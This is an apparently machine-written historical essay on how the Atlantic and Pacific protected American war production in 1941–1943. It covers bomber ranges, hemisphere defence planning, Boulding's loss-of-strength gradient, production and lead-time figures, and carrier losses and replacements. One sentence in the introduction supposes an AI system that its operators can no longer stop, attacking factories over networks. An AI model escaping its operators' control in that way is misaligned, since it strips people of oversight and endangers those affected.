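# The oceans as protection for American war production, 1941 to 1943, and whether anything similar exists against an adversary on global networks

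## What did it mean for American industry to be out of reach?

The United States entered the Second World War in December 1941 and lost nearly every battle it fought for about six months. Japanese aircraft wrecked much of the battle fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Japan took Guam and Wake Island within weeks and the Philippines by May 1942. German submarines (U-boats) sank merchant ships within sight of the Atlantic coast. American war production rose throughout these defeats. When production peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, the country was making almost as many munitions as its allies and enemies combined, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996), a National Defense University study.

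One explanation is distance. Two oceans separated the factories from enemies, who could do them little damage, so the United States could lose battles without losing output. This explanation is plausible but easy to overstate, because the country also had millions of unemployed workers, weapons orders that predated Pearl Harbor, and allies who were already fighting.

The claim also matters today because an opponent who works through computer networks, whether a hostile state or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop, can reach a factory's computers without crossing an ocean. Whether industry has any comparable protection from such an opponent depends on exactly what the oceans did in 1941.

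### Sanctuary, and three ways to stop a factory

A sanctuary is a place where a belligerent can produce, train and repair because the enemy cannot attack it in any sustained way. An oilfield that a submarine shells briefly can still be in a sanctuary, since the pumps will probably be working the next morning, but one that bombers hit every week is not. The definition includes training and repair because a country that has lost an army needs somewhere to raise the next one. Charles Kirkpatrick, in a short official history of the defence of the Americas (1991), notes that the U.S. Army grew from fewer than 200,000 men to more than 8 million and that foreign attack never interfered with the training.

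An enemy can stop a factory by capturing the ground it stands on, as Germany did across the western Soviet Union in 1941. It can also wreck the factory by sabotage or from the air, as German bombers often did in Britain. Or it can cut off the factory's fuel and raw materials, as American submarines later did to Japan.

Distance affects invasion, bombing, sabotage and attacks on supplies differently. An invasion across an ocean needs a battle fleet, troopships and air cover, and every ton of supply has to make the same crossing. A bombing campaign needs either very long-range aircraft or an airfield close by. Sabotage needs a handful of people and a way ashore. Distance can help an attacker who targets supplies, because submarines have more chances to find a cargo on a longer crossing. A country safe from invasion could therefore still run short of ore for its aluminium plants.

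### December 1941 to December 1943

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 1941 | Japanese carrier aircraft attack Pearl Harbor |
| 8–11 December 1941 | The United States declares war on Japan; Germany and Italy declare war on the United States |
| December 1941 | Japan takes Guam and Wake Island |
| January–July 1942 | U-boats sink merchant ships in great numbers off the East and Gulf coasts and in the Caribbean |
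| April–May 1942 | American and Filipino forces on Bataan and Corregidor surrender |
| Early May 1942 | Battle of the Coral Sea turns back a Japanese invasion force bound for New Guinea |
| June 1942 | Japan loses four carriers at Midway and occupies two of the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska |
| August 1942 | U.S. Marines land on Guadalcanal; Brazil enters the war |
| November 1942 | American and British armies land in north-west Africa |
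| February 1943 | Japan completes its withdrawal from Guadalcanal |
| May 1943 | American troops retake Attu in the Aleutians |
| November 1943 | U.S. Marines take Tarawa in the central Pacific |
| Late 1943 | American munitions output reaches its peak |

Every American defeat in this list happened at sea or on an island. The nearest thing to a land campaign at home was the fighting for Attu, some 2,800 miles from Seattle. *Guarding the United States and Its Outposts* (Conn, Engelman and Fairchild) dates that fighting to 11–30 May 1943.

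Kirkpatrick holds that any risk of a Japanese landing on the West Coast disappeared after the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway, yet the number of soldiers assigned to continental defence peaked at 379,000 more than a year later, in July 1943. Fewer than half were combat troops.

### The oceans and the bombers

To return to base, a bomber needs a range of more than twice the distance to its target, to allow for headwinds and navigation errors. The distances below are approximate, in statute miles along the shortest path. The aircraft ranges are even less precise, because range fell sharply with the weight of the bombs.

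| Route | Distance one way | What an Axis bomber of 1941 could manage |
|---|---|---|
| Brest, in occupied France, to New York | 3,350 miles | Germany's Focke-Wulf Condor could fly about 2,200 miles in all, its standard Heinkel 111 about 1,400 |
| Tokyo to San Francisco | 5,100 miles | Japan's Mitsubishi G4M could fly somewhat over 3,000 miles without bombs, and far less with them |
| Dakar, in French West Africa, to Natal, in Brazil | 1,870 miles | A Condor could get there, but not back |
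| Halifax, Nova Scotia, to New York | 600 miles | A Condor could make the return trip comfortably |

To bomb New York from France and return, Germany needed an aircraft with about three times the range of its best, the Condor. Detroit, where much of the motor industry stood, was several hundred miles further. The Condor was for a long time the German air force's only four-engined long-range bomber, and an article on HistoryNet describes it as an airliner hastily converted for sea patrol and not well suited to the job.

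Japan had shown at Pearl Harbor that ships could carry aircraft most of the way to a distant target. But carriers withdraw after a raid, and repeating the attack week after week off California would have required fuel, repair yards and replacement aircrew nearby. Japan had no bases in the eastern Pacific to supply them, which is one reason Kirkpatrick gives for thinking that no foreign power could have managed more than a nuisance raid.

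The last two rows of the table explain what worried American planners.

### Why planners feared an airfield more than a fleet

By the late 1930s, Army and Navy planners had settled on the premise that no air or surface attack could seriously threaten the continental United States unless a hostile power first gained a foothold elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. *The Framework of Hemisphere Defense*, the Army's official history of the subject, explains their reasoning in its opening chapter, "The Problem of Hemisphere Defense" (Conn and Fairchild 1960). An invasion or large naval attack would need air support, which could not come straight across the ocean in any strength but could come from land bases on the American side. The Army's main aim therefore became to keep any enemy from getting an airfield within bombing distance of the United States or the Panama Canal, through which the fleet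 moved between the oceans.

In April 1939 a joint Army and Navy committee predicted that Germany and Italy would move into Latin America in stages, first through trade, then political interference, then military bases, and that their first military move would be to occupy the area around Natal, on the eastern bulge of Brazil. The bulge was closer to Africa than to the nearest Caribbean island. TIME's *Latin America*, a magazine article on hemisphere defence, put it ten hours' flying from Dakar. The bulge had no land defences, and American aircraft based in the Caribbean could not reach it. Whoever occupied it first would also be very hard to remove, which was a reason to station American troops there. The United States then spent nearly three years negotiating for Brazil's permission to do so.

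A German squadron at Natal would still have been some 3,200 miles from the Panama Canal and even further from Florida. The planners knew this, and thought of Natal as a first step from which the Axis might extend its control to places within range of the canal. The northern route was shorter. If Britain fell, an enemy might come by way of Newfoundland and the St Lawrence. Even the bombers Germany already had could have reached the factories of the north-east from Nova Scotia.

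Army intelligence estimated in the summer of 1939 that Germany and Italy had more than 3,000 aircraft able to fly the South Atlantic with a bomb load. That looks like a wild overestimate, because the Heinkel 111 did not have the range even for a one-way flight and German factories built fewer than 300 Condors in the entire war. Kirkpatrick thinks the fears were exaggerated throughout, since neither Germany nor Italy had the shipping and supplies to land a large force in the Americas. Conn and Fairchild are a little more cautious in their closing chapter, *Some Conclusions and Observations*. They find that Hitler never stated any aim beyond the Old World except revenge on the United States, for instance by bombarding New York. But Germany did plan in 1940 to sweep through Spain and take Gibraltar and north-west Africa, and Hitler postponed the operation to attack the Soviet Union first. If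 he had gone ahead, an attack across the ocean from Dakar would have looked much more plausible. The Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942 ended that possibility.

So the oceans protected the factories only while a fleet kept the enemy from taking bases along the way. In the Pacific that was the American fleet, and in the Atlantic it was very largely the British one. *The Framework of Hemisphere Defense*, in a shortened version that the Army printed in 1964, judges that by late 1941 American forces were strong enough to make a sustained attack on the hemisphere "an unprofitable venture". That is a weaker claim than saying an attack was impossible. Keeping it unprofitable also took many troops, and in July 1942 three quarters of the Army's roughly 800,000 troops in active theatres and defence commands were still in the Western Hemisphere.

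### Strength and distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding turned this idea into a simple model. He argued that a country is strongest at home and that its strength falls as it operates further away, which he summarized as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). He called the rate of fall the loss-of-strength gradient.

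An illustration with invented numbers shows how it works. Countries A and B lie 4,000 miles apart. A can muster 100 units of strength at home and B can muster 70, and each loses 15 units for every 1,000 miles it travels. At a distance of x thousand miles from A, the two strengths are:

- A: 100 − 15x
- B: 70 − 15(4 − x)

On B's coast (x = 4), A has 40 units against B's 70 and will probably lose. On A's coast (x = 0), B has 10 units against A's 100. The two are equal, at 55 units each, 3,000 miles from A. The same gradient therefore explains both how A can lose repeatedly near B's shores and why its own shores are in no danger. The United States was in roughly this position in the spring of 1942, with the Philippines at the far end of the line.

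If B seizes an island 1,000 miles from A and builds up 50 units there, it can bring 35 units to bear on A's coast instead of 10. To bring 35 to bear from home, it would have to raise its home strength from 70 to 95. The planners feared that an enemy would use Natal in this way. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) recounts that Boulding used the same logic to argue for stationing American forces in Europe rather than adding to America's total power.

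The model, as *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (Buhaug 2010) describes it, also predicts that battles should occur where the two sides' projected strengths are about equal. The Coral Sea, Midway and Guadalcanal fit this prediction well enough, though it is easy to find a fit in hindsight.

Nobody can put real numbers into the formula. Boulding thought in 1962 that measuring strength was difficult but feasible, but by 1989, Pickering notes, he considered it "virtually impossible". A more serious problem is that the gradient predicts who would win a contest of strength at a given place, and an attacker does not have to win one to burn down an aircraft plant. Thirty-five units against 100 might be enough. The slope also differs from weapon to weapon. In 1942 it was extremely steep for a German bomber, which could not reach New York, and much gentler for a U-boat, which could cross the Atlantic,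 operate off the American coast for some weeks and go home. It also changes over time. Kirkpatrick observes that by 1946 nobody doubted that the Americas were, or soon would be, within range of attack from overseas.

### Two verdicts

Kirkpatrick concludes that the physical security of the continental United States during the war was "virtually absolute". He writes that Axis forces never interrupted American industry as it supplied the country and its allies. He was writing for an Army series marking the war's fiftieth anniversary, which may have led him to overstate, but his claim is specific enough to check against the record of shellings, fires and landings.

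The economic historian Alan Milward, looking at production, came to much the same view. In a passage of *War, Economy and Society* (1979) that Gropman quotes, Milward finds no active Axis interference in the workings of the American economy "apart from sinking its ships and killing its citizens". In Britain and the Soviet Union, German forces destroyed a considerable amount of industrial plant. Gropman ranks the two ocean barriers as the most important of America's advantages, ahead of its raw materials, its transport and its large skilled workforce. That ranking does not follow from Milward's finding, because a factory that is safe from bombing still needs orders, workers and materials to expand.

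Milward's exception for ships is a large one. War industry could not do without oil and bauxite (the ore of aluminium). Both came from around the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico and travelled by ship through those waters, where U-boats were sinking merchant ships in the first half of 1942.

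## How did war output grow between 1940 and the end of 1943?

In December 1941, American factories were building military aircraft at a rate of 29,000 a year. Two years later the rate was 105,000. Both figures come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. The 1941 rate was high for a country just entering the war because the build-up had started well before. British and French orders came first, and large American programmes followed in the summer of 1940. The government then paid for factories that took a year or more to produce much.

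### The figures

Munitions output means the weapons, ships, aircraft, vehicles and ammunition produced in a given period.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,028 | 19,433 | 47,836 | 85,898 | 96,318 |
| Weight of airframes and spares, million pounds | 25 | 90 | 315 | 759 | 1,101 |
| Tanks | 309 | about 4,000 | 23,884 | 29,497 | 17,565 |
| Naval combat ships, thousand displacement tons | – | 162 (from July 1940) | 431 | 1,402 | 1,047 |
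| Maritime Commission ships, mostly merchant ships | – | 136 (from July 1940) | 760 | 1,949 | 1,786 |
| Total munitions, billion dollars at 1943 costs | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |

The aircraft figures come from *The Production Record*. The tank and ship figures come from Gropman, who draws mostly on tables by the War Production Board, the main civilian agency for war industry from 1942. The Board's tables combine the eighteen months from July 1940 to December 1941, so the tank figure for 1941 is an estimate, made by subtracting the 309 tanks of 1940 from the combined total. The munitions totals are also the Board's, as reproduced in *The Paradox of Planning*, an economic study of wartime controls by Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996).

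A count of aircraft understates the growth in production. The number built rose fourteenfold between 1940 and 1943, but their total weight rose about thirtyfold because heavy bombers replaced light trainers. Nearly half the aircraft built in 1941 were trainers.

The series below all show a large increase in 1943, but their dollar totals depend on what they cover. Eliot Janeway's 1951 history of the mobilization, quoted by Landon-Lane and Rockoff, has munitions output rising from more than $30 billion in 1942 to just under $60 billion in 1943, close to the Board's own series. Adding war construction and new factories brings the totals to $66.1 billion and $79.8 billion, a rise of only a fifth. This broader total fell in 1944 because most of the building was over. The economist Simon Kuznets preferred lower figures, $28.7 billion for 1942 and $48.2 billion for 1943. He reasoned that a new tank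 factory wasted labour and materials that a long-established tractor factory would have saved, so its costs exaggerated its output.

Gropman dates the monthly peak of war production to November 1943. The annual total for 1944 was higher only because 1943 began at a much lower level. Aircraft production peaked in March 1944 and ammunition production in January 1945.

### Orders and factories before Pearl Harbor

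Before 1939, American aircraft makers had little reason to mass-produce. An order for fifty planes counted as large, and skilled mechanics assembled each one from the floor up. Britain and France changed this by ordering in quantity, and Gropman credits their purchases with helping to lay the foundation for the industry's later growth.

After Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, the American government began funding war production on a much larger scale. President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, which seemed out of reach at the time. In the second half of 1940 Congress voted $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy together had spent in the 1937 fiscal year. The naval expansion act of 19 July 1940 raised the authorised fleet to 35 battleships, 20 aircraft carriers and 88 cruisers, plus hundreds of smaller ships. The large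 carriers that joined the Pacific fleet in 1943 had been ordered before the country was at war.

By early 1941 Britain had almost run out of money to pay for its orders. The Lend-Lease Act, which Roosevelt signed on 11 March, let the president supply munitions without payment to any country whose defence he judged vital to that of the United States. The Act kept foreign demand going, though allied orders also competed with the American forces for what the factories made. The Army planned in 1941 for more than 210 divisions but eventually raised 89. By its own estimate, it had meanwhile sent allies enough equipment for another 101.

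Many companies had come out of the Depression with idle plant, and even when they had orders they did not want to build more for a war that might not come. A law of June 1940 allowed a federal lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, to finance new plants, and in August the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation for the same purpose. Companies that used their own money could write off the cost of a munitions plant against tax over five years. The Senate Finance Committee approved this tax break by 11 votes to 10. After Pearl Harbor the government paid for most factory construction, which Gropman thinks Congress would never have accepted in 1940.

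The results were slow to appear. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. The new factories also needed machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, and the small industry that made them could not expand quickly. The Martin company's aircraft plant at Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942 but had only half its tools by then. According to *The Production Record*, the aircraft industry was not largely tooled up until the end of 1942.

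### Lead times

Lead time is the delay between ordering a weapon or factory and receiving its output. *The Production Record* traces it for the Army's twelve main combat aircraft, taking the delivery of the 500th as the sign that quantity production was well under way. Five of them are enough to show the range:

| Aircraft | Design begun | First production aircraft | 500th delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
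| B-17 heavy bomber | August 1934 | 1939 | April 1942 |
| B-24 heavy bomber | September 1938 | June 1941 | June 1942 |
| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | August 1941 | May 1942 |
| B-29 very heavy bomber | June 1940 | July 1943 | July 1944 |
| P-47 fighter | July 1940 | December 1941 | December 1942 |

Designers had begun all twelve models by January 1941, and these made up about three fifths of all the combat planes that the Army and Navy accepted between July 1940 and August 1945. If designers had started a new fighter the day after Pearl Harbor, the 500th plane would have arrived in December 1943 at the pace of the P-51, the fastest of the twelve. At the average pace of the five models begun after 1938, which took three years, it would have arrived in December 1944.

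Spending on factory construction began to fall after the third quarter of 1942, but munitions output kept rising for a little over a year afterward.

The share of 1943 output that rested on decisions made before Pearl Harbor can only be estimated, because production statistics record when a weapon was delivered, not when someone decided to build it. The estimate also depends on which decisions are counted. At the 1941 rate, factories would have produced $8.5 billion of munitions in 1943 instead of $56.4 billion, which puts the minimum share at about 15 per cent. Of the roughly $14.5 billion spent on factory construction from 1940 to 1942, about $6 billion, or two fifths, was spent before 1942, and some of the 1942 spending must have gone on finishing plants begun the year before. Nearly all the combat aircraft designs came from decisions made before Pearl Harbor.

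Two fifths is therefore a reasonable minimum for the share of output from new plants, if a dollar of construction bought about the same capacity each year. That share excludes the car factories, which were already years old and got most of their war work through decisions made in 1942.

Because war plants took time to build and equip, much of the American war industry that the oceans protected in 1942 was still building sites and half-equipped plants. That was the year of the worst defeats and the heaviest construction. If an enemy had been able to bomb these sites, most of the damage would have been to output in 1943.

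### The conversion of the car industry

American industry as a whole grew less than munitions production did. Gropman, who rejects talk of a production miracle, points out that total industrial output rose by 45 per cent between 1941 and 1944, compared with 38 per cent in the peacetime years from 1921 to 1924. The share of the country's output that went to war changed far more, rising from less than 2 per cent in 1939 to 40 per cent in 1944.

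Much of this shift came from converting civilian factories to war production, and the car industry mattered most. In 1937 it had built 4.7 million cars, while the entire aircraft industry built 3,100 planes. But car companies were slow to convert. Tassava's overview of the American war economy explains that executives feared losing customers to rivals that kept making civilian goods. In 1940 Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers union proposed using car plants to build aircraft, and the companies rejected the idea.

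The government was divided as well. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the price-control office, ordered a cut in car production because cars were using up steel that the arms programme needed. The Office of Production Management, staffed largely by industrialists, believed the decision was its to make, and in August Roosevelt took its side. Cuts began on 30 November. The journalist Bruce Catton, whom Gropman calls "hardly unbiased", wrote that even a month after Pearl Harbor the office's head, former General Motors president William Knudsen, was asking carmakers which of them could make machine guns. The last civilian car left the line on 10 February 1942.

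The motor companies went on to make more than half of all aircraft engines, a third of the machine guns, and 80 per cent of tanks and tank parts. They delivered sooner when the new product was similar to the old one. The Army could take trucks almost straight from civilian production lines. Aircraft were much harder, and Tassava finds that the carmakers contributed substantially to aircraft production only from 1943. Ford planned a complete B-24 bomber assembly line at Willow Run, near Detroit, but fell behind most of the established aircraft firms and needed more of their help than it had expected. In 1944, however, Willow Run produced a greater weight of airframes than any other plant in the country.

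Aircraft firms also learned to build planes with less labour. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. At Republic's Farmingdale plant, the labour needed for a P-47 fell from 22,200 hours to 9,100. Much of the increase in output in 1943 must have come from such gains in factories that were already open.

The published aircraft totals somewhat overstate how many planes were ready to fight. Assembly lines work best when the design stays the same, but combat kept creating demand for more armour, different guns or extra fuel. The Army therefore kept the lines running and sent many finished planes to modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. A heavy bomber already counted as delivered might need several hundred more hours of work. Some manufacturers also neglected spare parts in order to deliver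 more complete planes. In August 1943 the Army ordered a cut in B-24 production of up to 200 planes to get parts for the bombers it already had.

### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

By 1941 the arms programme was running short of metal. The government first tried rating contracts by priority and requiring suppliers to fill the higher-rated orders first. An official who gave every contract the top rating could not be blamed for a late one, so most contracts got it. Officials then created higher ratings, which were overused too. The underlying fault was that ratings set the order in which contracts received metal without limiting the total amount they could demand.

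No one knew how much raw material the military would need. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, the services' joint purchasing body, estimated that an army of 4 million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the actual requirement was nearly a million tons.

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed quantities of three metals. It worked in this order:

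1. Seven agencies, among them the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed.
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. An agency that received less than it had asked for cut its own programme to fit.
4. It divided the allotment among its main contractors, who passed allotment numbers (in effect ration tickets) to their subcontractors and finally to the mills.

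In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel when the supply was 15.4 million. The War Production Board allotted them 16.7 million, and they passed on 15.9 million to their contractors. The mills could fill nearly all of those orders.

### How much credit do the planners deserve?

Janeway thought that the Controlled Materials Plan had won the production war, and wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Many later histories agreed. The Army's official history of economic mobilization compared the plan's launch to D-Day. *The Production Record* is more measured but also favourable. It reports that the Army Air Forces were satisfied with the distribution of aluminium only once the plan was in force, and that after the summer of 1943 shortages held up aircraft only in isolated cases. It attributes this partly to better methods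 of working the metal.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan came too late to have done what Janeway claimed. He compared annual totals for a year without the plan and a year with it. But the plan began on a trial basis only in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, and by then monthly munitions output had reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. They also tested the monthly totals for sudden changes in the rate of growth and found two, neither of them when the plan came in. In January 1942 the monthly increase became nearly seven times as large, and in December 1943 output began to fall.

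The ration tickets are a second sign that steel was probably no longer very scarce by the third quarter of 1943. In that quarter the agencies passed on to contractors only 93 per cent of the carbon steel allotted to them, and people do not usually leave tickets unused for something they desperately need. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium in October, and both then fell because orders were falling.

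They attribute the growth in output to profit and time rather than planning. They liken the mobilization to the California gold rush because companies and workers rushed in when the government offered good prices and cheap finance. Corporate profits after tax rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942, at 1939 prices. The slow start may reflect the time it took to build the factories.

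Janeway's version is very hard to reconcile with the timing, because most of the increase he credits to the plan happened before anyone had to obey it. The plan may still have had a smaller effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's estimates are mostly positive, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and they accept that the plan could have raised productivity in the Maritime Commission's shipyards by up to 12 per cent. Their argument also doesn't cover everything the War Production Board did. In late 1942, Tassava recounts, its chairman, Donald Nelson, persuaded the services to scale back demands for 1943 that the economy could not meet. The gold rush comparison also understates the government's role. Prospectors chose where to dig, but in wartime the government decided which weapons it wanted, paid for most of the plants and banned car production.

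Gropman complains that the agencies came late and worked badly. The first, the War Resources Board, was created in August 1939 and lasted about three months. The National Defense Advisory Commission of May 1940 had seven members, no chairman and no power to make decisions. The Office of Production Management, founded in January 1941, could only advise the president on priorities. In August 1941 Roosevelt added the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board and made Nelson its executive director. Nelson now outranked Knudsen on priorities but still worked under him at the Office of Production Management. The War Production Board replaced both agencies in January 1942. Nelson had wide formal powers, but he left the buying of weapons to the Army and Navy, and Roosevelt rarely backed him in disputes.

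That backing went instead to James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice who took charge of the new Office of War Mobilization in May 1943. Byrnes began with a staff of ten, while the War Production Board had some 20,000, but he could settle disputes between agencies because everyone knew the president would not overrule him. Gropman regards this as the first arrangement that worked. The office was created only about six months before output peaked, so it cannot explain the growth any better than the Controlled Materials Plan can.

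There was certainly waste, as when the War Department ordered plants it did not need and locomotive works switched to tanks although locomotives were needed more. Gropman concludes that a better-run mobilization would have produced more and sooner. Aircraft output missed the president's targets by a fifth in 1942 and by nearly a third in 1943, but this is poor evidence for that conclusion because Gropman himself calls Roosevelt's thinking on numbers extravagant. The car industry is better evidence, because its plants and workforce already existed and a stronger agency could probably have had them on war work some months earlier. Such an agency could have done much less about the time needed to design a bomber or equip a new factory, and on that point Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain the slow start better.

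## How were the early defeats in the Pacific absorbed?

New plants delivered little before the end of 1942, so the United States fought the first year of the Pacific war almost entirely with ships ordered in peacetime. In that year it lost four of its six front-line fleet carriers, an army in the Philippines and every prewar base west of Midway. Repair yards made up for some of these losses within months, and ships already under construction replaced others in 1943, but the loss of the army in the Philippines was permanent.

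### What the country lost

| Place and date | Losses | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | About 2,400 people killed, 188 aircraft destroyed, all eight battleships hit and four of them sunk | Three battleships back in service by March 1942, one late that year and two in 1944; Arizona and Oklahoma never returned |
| Guam, 10 December 1941 | A garrison of a few hundred | American forces retook the island in 1944 |
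| Wake, 23 December 1941 | About 450 marines and more than 1,000 civilian builders | Japan held the island until 1945 |
| Philippines, December 1941 to May 1942 | Half the heavy bombers on the first day; later about 75,000 American and Filipino soldiers on Bataan and more than 11,000 on Corregidor | American forces landed again in October 1944 |
| Dutch East Indies, early 1942 | 18 ships of a combined American, British, Dutch and Australian fleet | New construction |
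| Guadalcanal campaign, August 1942 to February 1943 | 24 Allied warships, including two fleet carriers | New construction |

Aircraft were the easiest to replace. At the December 1941 rate, American factories built 188 planes in little more than two days, although many were trainers.

The navy was able to recover the battleships because they sank in Pearl Harbor, which is only about 45 feet deep. Salvage crews could patch the hulls, pump them out and send the ships to the West Coast for rebuilding. The navy would have recovered none of them if they had sunk in the open Pacific.

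The Navy also turned out to need its battleships less than it had expected. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took over the Pacific Fleet after the attack on Pearl Harbor, had a battleship force available in June 1942 but kept it away from Midway. He explained in his report on the battle, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, that the battleships would have needed escorts that were more useful with the carriers.

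The ships lost in the Dutch East Indies were mostly old. The American ships there came from the Asiatic Fleet, and almost all of that fleet's 45 warships predated the naval expansion of the 1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

Shipyards and factories could not replace the soldiers captured in the Philippines, many of whom died as prisoners, so the Army raised new divisions at home. Lost territory took even longer to regain, and the loss of South-East Asia cut the Allies off from most of the world's natural rubber.

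### The dockyard and the fuel tanks

The Japanese pilots at Pearl Harbor attacked ships and airfields. They left alone the main repair shops, the submarine base and about 4.5 million barrels of fuel oil in open tanks. Without these the fleet would probably have had to work from California, adding a crossing of some 2,400 miles to each end of every cruise. Nimitz later thought that losing the oil alone would have lengthened the war by two years. That seems too long, since California had plenty of oil, but the tankers to carry it would have been hard to find while U-boats were sinking so many in the Atlantic.

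The dockyard proved valuable in May 1942, when the carrier Yorktown came back from the Coral Sea with damage that, by one estimate, would take three months to repair. Nimitz told the yard, "We must have this ship back in three days," and the Yorktown sailed for Midway with hundreds of workmen still aboard. There its aircraft destroyed one Japanese carrier and helped to destroy another. Parshall (2022), in *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?*, reports that Nimitz was prepared to fight without the Yorktown, sending two carriers against as many as five.

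### A ledger of the fleet carriers

Carriers came in three types, and published totals often mix them. Fleet carriers were large and fast, while light carriers were equally fast but held only about a third as many aircraft. Escort carriers were small and slow, and mostly protected convoys, ferried planes and supported landings. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Carrier Designations and Names* lists 102 carriers commissioned during the war. Seventeen were fleet carriers of the Essex class and nine were light carriers, leaving 76 escort carriers. A University of Oregon summary compares 117 American carriers "of all kinds" with 17 Japanese ones, but because the American figure combines the three types, the comparison is a poor guide to who would win a fleet battle.

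The tally below covers only fleet carriers and leaves out Ranger. That ship stayed in the Atlantic because the navy did not think it fit to face the Japanese, according to *Carrier Versus Carrier (Us Versus Them)* (Cox, 2017).

| Date | Event | Fleet carriers left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1941 | Lexington, Saratoga and Enterprise are in the Pacific; Yorktown, Hornet and Wasp are in the Atlantic | 6 |
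| January 1942 | A submarine torpedoes Saratoga, which is out of action until June | 6 |
| 8 May 1942 | Lexington sinks in the Battle of the Coral Sea | 5 |
| 7 June 1942 | Yorktown sinks after the Battle of Midway | 4 |
| 31 August 1942 | A submarine torpedoes Saratoga again | 4 |
| 15 September 1942 | A submarine sinks Wasp near Guadalcanal | 3 |
| Late October 1942 | Hornet sinks in the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands | 2 |

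The Pacific Fleet's carrier strength was at its lowest in late October 1942. Saratoga was still under repair, and Enterprise had bomb damage from the battle that sank Hornet, so for some weeks the fleet had no fully working fleet carrier. Japan was in no condition to take advantage, because the same battle had sent its carrier Shokaku back to dock for repairs and killed many of its best airmen.

The navy then borrowed a carrier from Britain. HMS Victorious reached Pearl Harbor in March 1943 and operated with Saratoga in the South Pacific from May until late July. By then several new American carriers were in commission, but their crews were still training or on their way to the front.

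| New carrier | Authorised or ordered | Keel laid | Entered service | Fleet carriers then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex | Authorised May 1938 | April 1941 | 31 December 1942 | 3 |
| Lexington | Ordered September 1940 | July 1941 | February 1943 | 4 |
| Yorktown | Authorised June 1940 | December 1941 | April 1943 | 5 |
| Bunker Hill | Ordered September 1940 | September 1941 | May 1943 | 6 |
| Intrepid | Authorised June 1940 | December 1941 | August 1943 | 7 |
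| Wasp | Ordered September 1940 | March 1942 | November 1943 | 8 |
| Hornet | Ordered September 1940 | August 1942 | November 1943 | 9 |

The first column of dates comes from MacDonald's *Evolution of Aircraft Carriers*, and the other two come from the Naval Historical Center's *Essex Class*. Navypedia says the keels of both Yorktown and Intrepid were laid on 1 December 1941, so builders had started five of the seven ships before Pearl Harbor.

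Four of the new carriers were named after lost ones, but each was already under construction when its namesake sank. The new Yorktown was called Bon Homme Richard until September 1942. The navy ordered two more Essex-class carriers on 15 December 1941, eight days after Pearl Harbor, and the first of them entered service in August 1944. It ordered another ten in August 1942, after Midway, and none of those was ready before September 1944. The big orders of 1940, the year of the naval expansion act, therefore supplied nearly all the fleet carriers that replaced the losses of 1942.

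The ships that fought in 1942 dated from even earlier decisions. The navy signed the contracts for the first Yorktown and Enterprise on 3 August 1933, with money from a public works programme, and they joined the fleet in 1937 and 1938. Hornet followed in October 1941, less than two months before Pearl Harbor. The construction also revived the shipbuilding industry. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 40 yards available for naval work by December 1941, more than four times as many as in 1933.

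The nine light carriers of the Independence class were the closest the navy came to improvising. It had already ordered the ships as cruisers from a yard at Camden, New Jersey, and had them finished as carriers instead. By MacDonald's count, three of the hulls were under construction before the war. All nine entered service in 1943.

The navy also hurried Essex, accepting the ship without its catapults, which had not arrived. Even so, Essex did not see combat until 31 August 1943, eight months after commissioning, when it raided Marcus Island with the new Yorktown and Independence. In early October six of the new carriers, three large and three light, attacked the Japanese garrison on Wake.

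### If the carriers had been lost at Midway

At Midway, Nimitz committed every carrier he had ready, Enterprise, Hornet and Yorktown, against four Japanese carriers. He lost Yorktown and sank all four Japanese carriers. Cox (2017) points out in *Battle of Midway* that the Americans could easily have lost the battle. Hornet's dive-bombers never found the enemy, and the Japanese carrier Akagi burned out after a single bomb hit. Cox thinks that if Akagi had survived, its aircraft might well have put all three American carriers out of action.

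Suppose they had, and Japan had lost nothing. The next table assumes that neither side lost any fleet carriers afterwards and that American shipyards kept to their actual dates. The Japanese column counts the six large carriers Japan had when the war began.

| End of | American carriers, actual | American carriers after a defeat at Midway | Japanese carriers after a victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
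| October 1942 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| December 1942 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| May 1943 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| November 1943 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The two American columns are identical from October 1942 because the navy actually fell to two carriers that autumn. An American defeat at Midway would have reduced it to two carriers four months earlier. It would have changed Japan's position far more, since the actual battle left Japan with only two of its original six carriers.

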